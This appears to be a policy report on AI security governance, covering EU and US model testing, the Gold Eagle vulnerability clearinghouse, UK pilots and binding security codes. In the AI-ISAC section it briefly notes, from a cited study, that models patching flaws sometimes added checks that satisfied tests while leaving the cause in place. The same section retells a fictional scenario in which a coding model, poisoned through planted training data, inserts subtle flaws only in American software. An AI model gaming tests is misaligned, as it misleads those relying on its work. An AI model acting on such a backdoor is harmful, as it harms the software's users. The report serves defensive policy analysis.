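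The second is a blueprint for access to models with advanced cyber abilities, which the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, are due to produce by the end of 2026. Some developers release such models only to selected organisations, and the Commission complains that they rarely explain how they choose them. The blueprint would set out criteria for different kinds of applicant, such as public authorities, infrastructure operators and researchers, along with security conditions they would have to meet. It would also cover what the EU should do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws access, which is a current concern because the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The blueprint is only guidance, so developers could ignore it.

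The third is a testing platform, also due by the end of 2026, run by ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Infrastructure operators and public authorities could use its simulated networks to test AI on tasks such as finding flaws or responding to incidents, without risking harm to real systems. Participants would bring their own tools and model access and pay their own costs. ENISA would decide who can take part and combine the results. The Commission wants to expand existing simulated networks before building new ones, which partly addresses the complaint that new bodies duplicate old ones.

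Only the evaluation project directly addresses whether models are safe to rely on. The other two mainly help defenders use AI, although a power company that tests a model on a simulated network may also learn how the model fails.

| Body | Host | Mandate | Main audience | Powers over developers | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA AI Security Center (2023) | US intelligence agency | Protect AI in national security systems from foreign adversaries | Defence contractors and owners of national security systems | None | Joint guidance |
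| UK AI Security Institute (2023) | UK science and technology department | Test advanced models for serious risks | Government and developers | None; access by agreement | Evaluations, research, free testing software |
| CAISSI (2023, under an earlier name) | NIST, in the US Commerce Department | Measure models' security risks and develop tests | Government and developers | None; access by agreement | Evaluations, with publication now stopped |
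| Japan's AI Safety Institute (2024) | Government-backed IT agency | Develop ways to evaluate AI | Japanese developers and businesses | None | Evaluation and red-teaming guides |
| EU evaluation capacity (planned for 2027) | To follow from a Commission call | Evaluate models and developers' precautions | Developers and the AI Office | None itself, but the AI Office can request access | Evaluation reports |
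| EU testing platform (due end of 2026) | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre | Try out AI for cyber defence | Infrastructure operators and public authorities | None | Test environment and combined results |

### Pre-release access under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Its third section sets up a scheme that lets the government examine some models before release.

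Under the scheme, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop classified tests of how good a model is at cyber operations, along with a threshold for designating it a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting CISA and several White House officials. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is likely to qualify. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the partners are supposed to use their early access to make critical infrastructure more secure.

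The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. An earlier draft in May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The arrangement is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence for new models.

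The order gave the main roles to the NSA, CISA and the Treasury. NIST has only a consulting role, although its centre, CAISI, has a record of evaluating models. For this work, the government evidently valued the ability to handle classified material and knowledge of adversaries over experience of testing models. People who favour existing institutions could cite this as evidence for their view, since two long-established security agencies got main roles.

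The tests measure a model's ability to attack other systems, not how easily an attacker could poison, steal or hijack the model itself. A model that is bad at hacking could still be easy to hijack. The scheme is primarily a response to AI-enabled attacks, though it might also improve AI system security if the government's testers reported weaknesses they happened to notice, or if the protections that the order requires for shared models spread to other uses.

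Very little about the scheme's operation is public. A White House official said the framework was complete by the early August deadline. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) then reported that only participating companies would see the details, and that it was unclear who the trusted partners would be or whether foreign governments could qualify. Later that month, Kosiba spoke of extensive conversations with developers but did not name any, and Defense One noted that his remarks did not show that the scheme was fully running. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the scheme covers among the things outsiders did not know.

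The White House told developers that the scheme would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The exclusion is understandable, because nobody can withdraw such a model once it is public. But the broker's chatbot runs on an open-weight model, so it gets no direct protection from the scheme.

The secrecy also makes it impossible for outsiders to judge the threshold. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. She proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as independent assessors, because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from developers. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. The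 agencies would keep the final decision, and the tests could stay classified. An extra assessor would take time, and the government has at most 30 days, but Liu's proposal would let somebody check the NSA's work without revealing the tests to attackers.

### The planned information centre for AI threats

Testing finds weaknesses before attackers use them, but once attacks begin, developers and governments also need to share what they see. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned the Department of Homeland Security, with help from CAISI and the White House's cyber office, to create the AI-ISAC that IT-ISAC opposed. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry.

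Just over six months later, on 3 February 2026, senior CISA official Nick Andersen told reporters that the plan was a "pre-decisional memo" still moving through government, with several options open and no launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* adds that officials were trying to avoid duplicating private groups. Andersen also wanted the centre to be good enough that the industry would not feel it had to create a parallel one. These remarks appear to be the latest public account of the plan, so the AI-ISAC seems to remain a proposal almost a year and a half after the government announced it.

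A group called AI-ISAC had already announced its own launch in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). It seems to be a private venture, though one speaker at its launch event had worked on AI strategy at CISA. Andersen's worry about parallel groups was therefore practical, and the shared name could confuse a company looking for the official centre.

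Banerjee and Aarne argue for a government-led AI-ISAC that connects frontier developers with national security agencies. Their main concern is that a foreign state could secretly alter a widely used model. In their opening scenario, set in 2028, Chinese intelligence operatives break into an AI company, learn how it filters its training data and fill public code repositories with material that gets through the filter. The coding model trained on this material inserts subtle flaws only when it recognises American software, and the company takes nine months to notice.

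The scenario is fictional, but it illustrates why sharing information might help. The company might notice a burst of odd files in its training data but not know who was responsible, while an intelligence agency might know that a foreign service was studying data filters but not which files it had planted. If they shared what they knew, the company could remove the files and warn other developers who had collected data from the same repositories. A dedicated body would also address a weakness in IT-ISAC's case for using existing centres, because the developers who study the models would be members.

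Some specialists support this. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. Information and incident sharing came second for importance, behind a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI assets, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, and the paper says that some of its recommendations could increase demand for those services. Its examples of such recommendations do not include information sharing, so the conflict of interest matters less here than for its advice on red-teaming and audits.

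The ranking still reflects only the opinions of a small group of experts, and it doesn't show who should run the sharing. Their top choice for cost-effectiveness was an open library of trusted AI security tools and advice, which an existing cyber centre could host immediately.

### Depending on developers' goodwill

Critics object that a body that relies on voluntary access sees only what developers choose to show it. A developer can decide which version to submit and when, or not take part at all. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House was urging Meta to join its voluntary reviews, to which OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting models. Pre-release testing also tends to miss models that a company uses internally and never plans to release. A developer embarrassed by a testing body may also be less helpful the next time.

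The usual reply is that partial access is much better than none. Developers get free, skilled outside testing, and they have an obvious reason to want flaws found before criminals find them. OpenAI's quick repair of ChatGPT Agent suggests that this can work. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press. This is encouraging, but similar support from companies that had not wanted to be tested would be more reassuring. Relying on goodwill works best with developers that are already fairly careful, and governments presumably worry more about the less careful ones.

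A government can also put pressure on developers without formally requiring anything. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, argues that after this the scheme was voluntary "in name only". The think tank opposes the administration politically, and Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. His description of the incentives is still convincing, because any developer deciding whether to cooperate would remember what happened to Anthropic.

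This kind of pressure can get testers access, but it weakens the trust that was supposed to justify a dedicated body. Companies that fear arbitrary restrictions may share as little as possible and have lawyers review every answer. Published rules would help because developers would know what cooperation involved and what would happen if they refused.

The EU has gone further towards such rules. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request access to the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them. If a developer breaks its obligations, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or ask it to withdraw the model. The planned evaluators would have no such powers, which might make developers more open with them. But under the EU's code of practice for these models, developers have to give the AI Office any external evaluation reports they have,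 so a company that invites the evaluators to test its model will know that its regulator will read the results.

Regulators also need people who can use their legal powers. The EU's evaluation capacity is not due until 2027. Until then, the Commission can request access to a model, but most of the leading testers it might want to use are based outside Europe.

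## The case for hands-on services over written advice

Excellent advice from a cyber centre might change nothing at the broker, because its only IT manager also looks after the phones and printers. People who favour hands-on services think many organisations are in this position, so they want centres to do more of the work themselves by scanning systems for flaws, ranking what they find, warning the owners and helping with repairs.

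Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that smaller infrastructure operators and municipalities may lack the resources to find and respond to new flaws on their own. It is also wasteful for thousands of firms that run the same software to check separately whether a reported flaw is real, when one competent team could do it for all of them.

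AI has made the case for hands-on services more pressing, because models now find software flaws faster than people can check them. Most of the newest services were set up in response, so they cover flaws in all kinds of software, not only AI systems.

### How Gold Eagle works

The US government launched Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse required by Executive Order 14409, on 14 July 2026. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. Large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos model, which may explain the Treasury's role. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the government had not said which agency would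 run Gold Eagle day to day. A month later, CISA said it was helping to do so.

Reports arrive through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). CISA sponsors the platform and the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University hosts it, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. The SEI also helped the government build Gold Eagle's intake system. The institute runs the CERT Coordination Center, which has spent decades connecting people who find flaws with people who can fix them.

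Suppose a researcher uses an AI model to find a flaw in a free software library that the broker's chatbot uses to open uploaded claim letters. Going by officials' descriptions, a report of the flaw would pass through roughly five steps.

1. The researcher submits the report through VINCE, which anyone can use, anonymously if they wish.
2. The clearinghouse checks whether the flaw is real, using automation and AI for some of the analysis.
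3. It merges the report with any others about the same flaw. It also tries to prevent duplicates by coordinating which software its participants scan.
4. Engineers from government and industry rank the confirmed flaws. If a report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in VINCE, and the library's maintainers hear about the flaw privately so that they can prepare a fix before it becomes public.
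5. The engineers help with the fix, and the clearinghouse passes it on to software vendors, infrastructure operators and federal agencies.

The last step was unfinished at the launch. The Record reported that administrators were still creating a way to share details of flaws without leaking them.

CISA's fact sheet of 14 August claimed less than the White House (2026) launch statement, which quoted Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, promising to "relentlessly patch vulnerabilities". The fact sheet, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, defines Gold Eagle as a software capability for taking in, validating and deduplicating reports at scale. That definition covers only the first three steps. Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, adds that CISA meant it to supplement existing programmes, with VINCE remaining the main tool for coordinated disclosure. So far,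 Gold Eagle may mostly be a better way of sorting reports, which is useful but much less than the White House announced.

The reports are called "AI-enabled" because AI helped to find the flaw, which could be in a web server, a payment system or the broker's document library. If it is in the library, the maintainers can release a fix and the broker benefits. However, no software update can rid language models of prompt injection, and a backdoor in a model's weights is not a coding error. Gold Eagle can therefore make the software around a model safer, but it offers little help with the model itself.

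Companies take part voluntarily, and Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix anything. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) relays a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting a flaw. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some protection when they share information about threats. But *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, noted that the act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 and advised companies to consider contracts as another source of protection. A White House official said in July that without renewal the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged".

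A central collection of unrepaired flaws is also an obvious target for attackers. Katie Moussouris, who founded the consultancy Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, asked why an attacker would break into a thousand organisations when one break-in could reveal all their flaws. A centre that offers only written advice does not create this risk.

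### The pilots in the UK and the United States

The UK government tried a more direct approach on its own systems. Its Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, held weekly hackathons where staff from nine government organisations used advanced AI models to look for flaws in their published code. Specialists from the NCSC and the AI Security Institute worked with them. The organisers chose published code because it had been checked before publication, so teams could share it with AI companies with little further review.

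The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how each team built its own method. One team passed every repository through six AI agents in sequence, each challenging the previous one's conclusions. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after confirming that a backup mechanism existed. A person then checked every line. Another team ran conventional scanning tools first and had models follow up the results, including by checking whether several small weaknesses could combine into a route for an attack. A third turned an audit of hundreds of services into reusable instructions for a model.

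In a month the teams produced 407 findings and spent £13,000 on using the models, or about £32 per finding, not including the cost of the staff who did the checking and repairs. Some of the findings were problems that departments already knew about and had contained by other means. Others were new and critical. One of these weaknesses let an outsider post a specially written comment on a proposed code change, part of which an automated process would run as a command. The outsider might then have stolen access tokens and tampered with the code of an important public service. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

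Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) credits two pilots with helping to identify and fix over 1,000 "potential" vulnerabilities, a total that had grown by October, and announces that the government will extend the programme. The first pilot's organisers had planned a second phase with more departments and non-public code. The total is an output measure, and a "potential" vulnerability is not necessarily one an attacker could have used. Still, the pilots are the best evidence so far for hands-on work, because people with the authority to repair the code took part in the search. The arrangement would be harder to reproduce for thousands of private companies.

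A smaller exercise was the closest of these to AI system security. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the institute's engineers spent two weeks testing whether models could find wrongly configured settings in the cloud platform it uses for research. An AI developer could run the same kind of check on the servers that hold its models.

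On 3 September, the Center for Internet Security (2026), a US non-profit, announced a pilot with OpenAI for state, local, tribal and territorial governments and infrastructure operators. The organisation runs the information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for these governments, so it already knows many of the bodies it wants to help. Participants of different sizes will use OpenAI's technology to find, confirm and rank flaws and to support repairs. OpenAI says it wants to reach smaller teams that lack resources.

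The announcement contained plans but no results. The organisers intend to publish recommendations and guidance on using AI for defence, which other local governments would have to carry out without the pilot's support. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in showing that local governments benefit from its products. A useful evaluation would report how many flaws the smallest participants repaired and how much outside help they needed.

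### Finding flaws is not fixing them

Moussouris's main criticism is that finding flaws was never the bottleneck. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she compares a disclosure programme without a repair process to an organism without a digestive system. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, decide who owns the faulty code, write a change, test it and get it to users. If a clearinghouse speeds up only the reporting, the queue for the other steps gets longer. Moussouris sells advice on these processes, but Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs describes the same problem. He said in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that every security team he had worked with had more repairs waiting than it could complete, even before AI added to them.

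Anthropic's public figures illustrate the queue. In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to Mythos to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and tracks them in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on 2 November the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Anthropic had yet to report another 193, had withdrawn 419, and had marked 1,654 as duplicates. All of these came from a pool of 37,966 findings, most of which were not yet in the ledger.

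Those figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counted 11,813 new findings and 15 new fixes between early September and early November. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and chose the harshest reading. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) checked VulnCheck's numbers against Anthropic's own dashboard, which counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The ledger marks 217 of these as fixed. Counting all 629 raises the share of reported flaws with a fix from about 4% to about 12%. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco also repair flaws in their own products that never appear in the ledger. Project Glasswing has therefore done more good than the count of 217 reflects, but most of the flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects still have no published fix.

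Part of the problem is checking whether reported flaws are real. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, went through 34 of the 45 reports he received from Anthropic. He concluded that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones, and he had yet to assess the other nine.

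Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that worries about validation were probably a bit outdated, since organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from AI's mistakes. Anthropic's figures partly support him, because outside security firms judged 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed to be valid. But that rate excludes findings they did not review and counts duplicates as valid. curl is only one project, but its volunteers had to spend time on 19 false alarms that a clearinghouse could have caught.

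Cornelißen runs his own small AI-assisted search for flaws and reports very different results. His team checks each finding and attaches reproducible evidence before any maintainer sees it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws the team reported to 15 projects. He has an interest in the comparison, and a service of that size may have picked easier flaws or more responsive projects. But the UK pilot's organisers also concluded that triage was essential and that unchecked findings would overwhelm the security teams.

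For now, a centre that wants to help with fixing probably has to pay for engineers, because AI models often fail to repair difficult flaws. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password manager company 1Password, tested two advanced models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, on six serious and complicated flaws. The researchers varied the instructions and how much freedom the models had. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change what the software did. Few patches passed. The models often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added checks that satisfied the tests but left the cause in place. The researchers began in May 2026 and deliberately chose hard cases, so newer models may do better, especially on simpler flaws.

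Gold Eagle's sponsors can reply that engineers from government and industry are supposed to help with repairs, but it is unclear whether there will be enough of them. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center lacks the funding for enough analysts to run a programme of this size. She expects that without more money, reports could wait weeks or even months for review. She also wants governments to fund the open-source maintainers who do the repairs. The bottleneck objection therefore supports moving money from finding flaws to fixing them, but does little to support a return to written advice.

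### Ranking flaws by danger

Most of the updates waiting to be installed may not matter much. Researchers and vendors publicly disclosed about 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 up to mid-November, and attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, whose figures appear in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), argued that defenders with tight resources need to know which vulnerabilities to deal with first. If the broker's software had 200 typical known flaws, attackers would be using about three of them. Its IT manager can install three updates this week but cannot test and install 200.

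Which flaws make up the 1.4% is known only afterwards, but a clearinghouse has to predict them. The figure also omits attacks nobody noticed, and some of the other flaws may be harmless only because their owners patched them promptly. A government has an advantage in predicting which flaws will be attacked, because its intelligence agencies know something about what foreign states and criminal gangs are after. Lorenc, though his company runs its own coordination project, called it a "really important role for the government" to tell people about a vulnerability and what they can do about it.

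No single ranking will suit everyone, however. Luta Security points out that at least two of the four criteria in CISA's directive to federal agencies on prioritising updates depend on the organisation, so a hospital and a bank may need to patch in a different order. The flaw in the document library is urgent for the broker, whose chatbot opens letters from strangers, but a firm that uses the library only for its own brochures could reasonably wait. The clearinghouse can rate how dangerous a flaw is in general, but somebody at the broker still has to know what software the firm runs and what it uses it for. That takes at least some in-house skill, and the service was offered because that skill was missing.

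Even a good list of vulnerabilities does not guarantee that organisations will act on it. CISA keeps a catalogue of more than 1,600 vulnerabilities that attackers have used, with deadlines for federal agencies to fix them, and Krell says agencies are missing the deadlines. If federal agencies can't keep up, a small company will probably need help installing the updates as well as a list.

### The side effects of patching quickly

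The other argument for these services is speed. Attackers can now use AI to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack within minutes, while the security firm Mandiant said in March that patches arrived on average seven days after exploits. Centres respond by telling everyone to hurry, but a patch changes a working system, and people who rush to install it have less time to find out what it breaks.

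In mid-November 2026, outages affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA within about a week. The NSA lost an internal network used for classified communications. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA outage to work that followed the previous month's alert about flaws in PHP, which AI had helped to find. He said some systems had "not come back up" after patching (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press). The NSA mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance. That same week, American authorities were also urging organisations to install a Java update.

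Microsoft blamed its outage on a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not the cause. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple an internal update. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of an attack, and officials saw no sign that the outages were connected. Security experts told The Straits Times that the rush to patch was probably a major factor in the disruptions generally, but this is partly an inference from the volume of updates. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security said emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

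Dangerous flaws should still be fixed quickly, because an outage of a few hours is usually better than a successful attack, and a delay gives attackers more time. But a rushed update could easily do more harm than a flaw that attackers are unlikely to use. A clearinghouse can reduce that harm by marking most updates as safe to delay for testing, and by suggesting temporary protection for systems that cannot go offline. The broker, for example, could stop accepting uploaded letters for a day while its IT manager tests the new version of the library.

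Moussouris wants new programmes to measure repair rates, time to patch and how often bugs recur, before and after launch, because otherwise nobody will know whether the programmes helped. The November outages are a reason to also count the updates that cause a failure, because a service that halves the time to patch could look successful on her measures while making its users' systems less reliable.

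## The case for binding security requirements

Nothing described so far requires the broker to protect its chatbot. The broker can ignore a guide, decline a test and leave a clearinghouse's warnings unread. Supporters of binding requirements think many companies will do that, because other people bear much of the loss from a breach. In their view, advice alone mainly reaches companies that were already careful, and the law should set minimum security requirements for the others.

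### Why a well-informed company might ignore good advice

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that an attacker takes over the broker's chatbot, causing £500,000 of harm. The broker would lose £100,000 of this through fraudulent refunds, repairs and lost business. Its customers and their banks would lose the other £400,000 when criminals exploited the stolen records. For £20,000 a year, the broker could cut the chance of a successful attack to 2% by restricting the chatbot's access and paying outside experts to test it.

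This would reduce the expected harm by 8% of £500,000, or £40,000 a year, so the spending is worthwhile for society as a whole. But the broker's own expected loss would fall by only 8% of £100,000, or £8,000, which is less than the £20,000 it would spend. Economists call the harm that falls on other people an externality, and a clearer guide from a cyber centre would not change the broker's calculation. Advice works better when protection is cheap. If the same measures cost £5,000, the broker would gain £3,000 overall and might only need someone to point this out.

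A legal requirement gives the broker a financial reason to comply if the penalty is large enough. Compliance leaves the broker £12,000 a year worse off, so if inspectors would catch a violation one year in ten, the fine must exceed £120,000 to make compliance cheaper. A requirement can also be wasteful if the measures cost more than the harm they prevent, as they would here at £50,000, and a regulator that sets one rule for thousands of firms will get some of these cases wrong.

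The gap between private and total losses is smaller than in this example if a company fears data protection fines or bad publicity. Making companies compensate their customers in full would close the gap without prescribing security measures, but victims of fraud often can't tell which company leaked their data.

In September 2026, ARI, the non-profit that proposed designating AI as critical infrastructure, and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for enforceable standards for advanced AI. They argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). Their main concern was catastrophic risks, but the same reasoning applies to ordinary security.

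### The UK's code of practice

The UK government has taken its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* part of the way from advice to obligation. DSIT based the code on the NCSC's 2023 guidelines and published it on 31 January 2025. Its 13 principles cover five phases of an AI system's life.

- In design, organisations should train staff about AI threats, design for security as well as performance, assess the threats, and keep people responsible for the system.
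- In development, they should keep track of their assets, secure their infrastructure and supply chain, document data, models and prompts, and test the system.
- In deployment, they should tell users how the system handles their data and what its limits are.
- In maintenance, they should provide security updates and monitor the system's behaviour.
- At the end of the system's life, they should dispose of data and models securely.

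Each principle contains more specific provisions, which follow the wording conventions of standards bodies. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a possibility. The Code is voluntary, but a company that wants to follow it has to do at least everything marked "shall".

The broker counts as a "developer" because it adapted a model, and as a "system operator" because it runs one. It must give the chatbot only the permissions it needs, re-run evaluations on the model it downloaded, and publish a policy for people who want to report flaws. If the model is poorly documented, the broker must record why it chose the model anyway. It is advised, but not required, to use independent security testers.

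Some of the Code's wording would cause problems if it became law. Under the Code, developers and operators "shall ensure" that their systems are designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". If David C of the NCSC is right that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, a court that took that wording literally could find almost any chatbot in breach. A sensible regulator would probably read it as a duty to limit the damage, and the government accepts elsewhere in the Code that some extra risk will remain whatever a company does. But companies that could be fined would want to know the regulator's interpretation in advance.

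### What the consultation showed

DSIT asked for views on a draft code between May and August 2024, and the UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports the results. DSIT received 123 responses, about two-thirds of them from organisations. Of the 116 respondents who answered the main question, 80% supported a voluntary code that would lead to a global standard, 11% opposed this and 9% did not know. Support for the draft's 12 principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The government later added a thirteenth, on disposal.

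Respondents were less happy with the level of detail in the draft, which only 45% thought was enough to improve security and 32% thought was not. The government wrongly called the 45% a majority, but it did commission a guide to implementing the Code. It also cut back the provisions on testing after some respondents called them too prescriptive and noted that there was no agreed international framework for red-teaming. Other respondents doubted whether the market could supply enough people with the skills to implement the Code.

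Some opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted mandatory requirements immediately. The government replied to the second group by citing how many respondents supported its approach. This is a weak reply, because DSIT had asked whether people agreed with its plan, not whether they preferred it to a law. The people who bear the external losses were also barely represented. Most individual respondents were security professionals or academics, and many of the organisations were trade bodies whose members would have to pay for compliance.

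The government also wrote that it had changed a provision on monitoring systems from "should" to "shall" in response to feedback, but the published Code still has "should". This slip matters little in a voluntary code, but in a law it would determine whether a regulator could fine a company for not monitoring.

*Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* applies the code's provisions to four scenarios: a chatbot that uses an outside company's model, a fraud detection system built on an open model, a company that sells access to its own large model, and a small organisation that develops or uses an open one. Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, wrote the guide for DSIT, and the NCSC reviewed it. Companies may use solutions other than those in the guide. They can also choose how often to act, since "regularly" can mean anything from continuously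 to once a year, depending on the risk. The guide does not explain how to verify that a company has met a provision, because Sotiropoulos left that to standards bodies and the certification industry. A regulator would need a way to verify compliance before it could fine companies fairly.

### From British code to European standard

DSIT took the Code to ETSI, a European standards organisation whose standards are free to download. ETSI (2025) issued a first version in April 2025 and adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as a full European Standard on 8 December. Ireland's cyber centre has mapped this standard to CyFun. Its provisions, including the duty to "withstand" attacks, are almost identical to the British ones. The main additions are notes on how its roles correspond to those in the EU's AI Act.

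National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. Companies remain free to ignore the standard, but a customer can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. A hospital that buys a chatbot, for example, has a good reason to do this, because it would bear some of the losses that the supplier might otherwise ignore.

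In January, the technology trade body techUK reported in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) that DSIT wanted more companies to use the standard, and that ETSI was still developing the document for assessing whether they conform. According to techUK, the government would soon update its own Code to match the standard. In May, the page for the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) still showed no update since it was first published.

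### Duties that already bind companies in the EU

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. It requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, to make them resistant to attacks such as data poisoning and deliberately misleading inputs. These duties were due to apply to most such systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

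Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have different duties. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including misuse of their models for cyberattacks, and adequately protect the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware products on the EU market, whether or not they contain AI. According to the European Commission, manufacturers must design secure products and manage vulnerabilities throughout each product's life. The act became law in December 2024. Manufacturers were due to start reporting flaws that attackers are exploiting in September 2026, and the whole act will apply by the end of 2027. If a product is also a high-risk AI system, meeting this act's security requirements generally counts as meeting those of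 the AI Act. The relationship between the two laws is complicated enough that the Commission consulted on guidance about it in March and April 2026.

Neither law would do much about the broker's chatbot, even if the broker sold policies in Ireland. Answering questions and approving small refunds is probably not a high-risk use, although pricing life or health insurance with AI would be. The Cyber Resilience Act would apply to companies that sold the broker its software, but it largely exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially, which might include the downloaded model. The EU has put most of the burden on suppliers and on uses where failure would be serious. This makes sense because the broker could not have found a backdoor in the model, but a careless business can still connect a safe product to all its customer records.

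A company can use technical standards to show that it complies with these laws. If the EU formally recognises a standard for this purpose, authorities presume that a company following it has met the corresponding legal requirements. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI launches approval process supporting Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that 17 draft ETSI standards for particular kinds of product, intended for this recognition, were out for consultation in August 2026.

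The AI standard does not seem to have that status. Estonia's catalogue of standards lists no linked directive or regulation for the national version, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). British officials had planned to make the text a European Standard so that it would align with the AI Act, according to the slides for NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*. It did become a European Standard, but a company that follows it still has to show separately that it complies with the AI Act.

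### The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK has no general law on AI security. Its main proposal for binding duties is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update the 2018 regulations for essential services such as power and water. As introduced in November 2025, the bill would extend those regulations to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. The maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bill might cover the company that runs the broker's IT, though it would not cover the broker itself.

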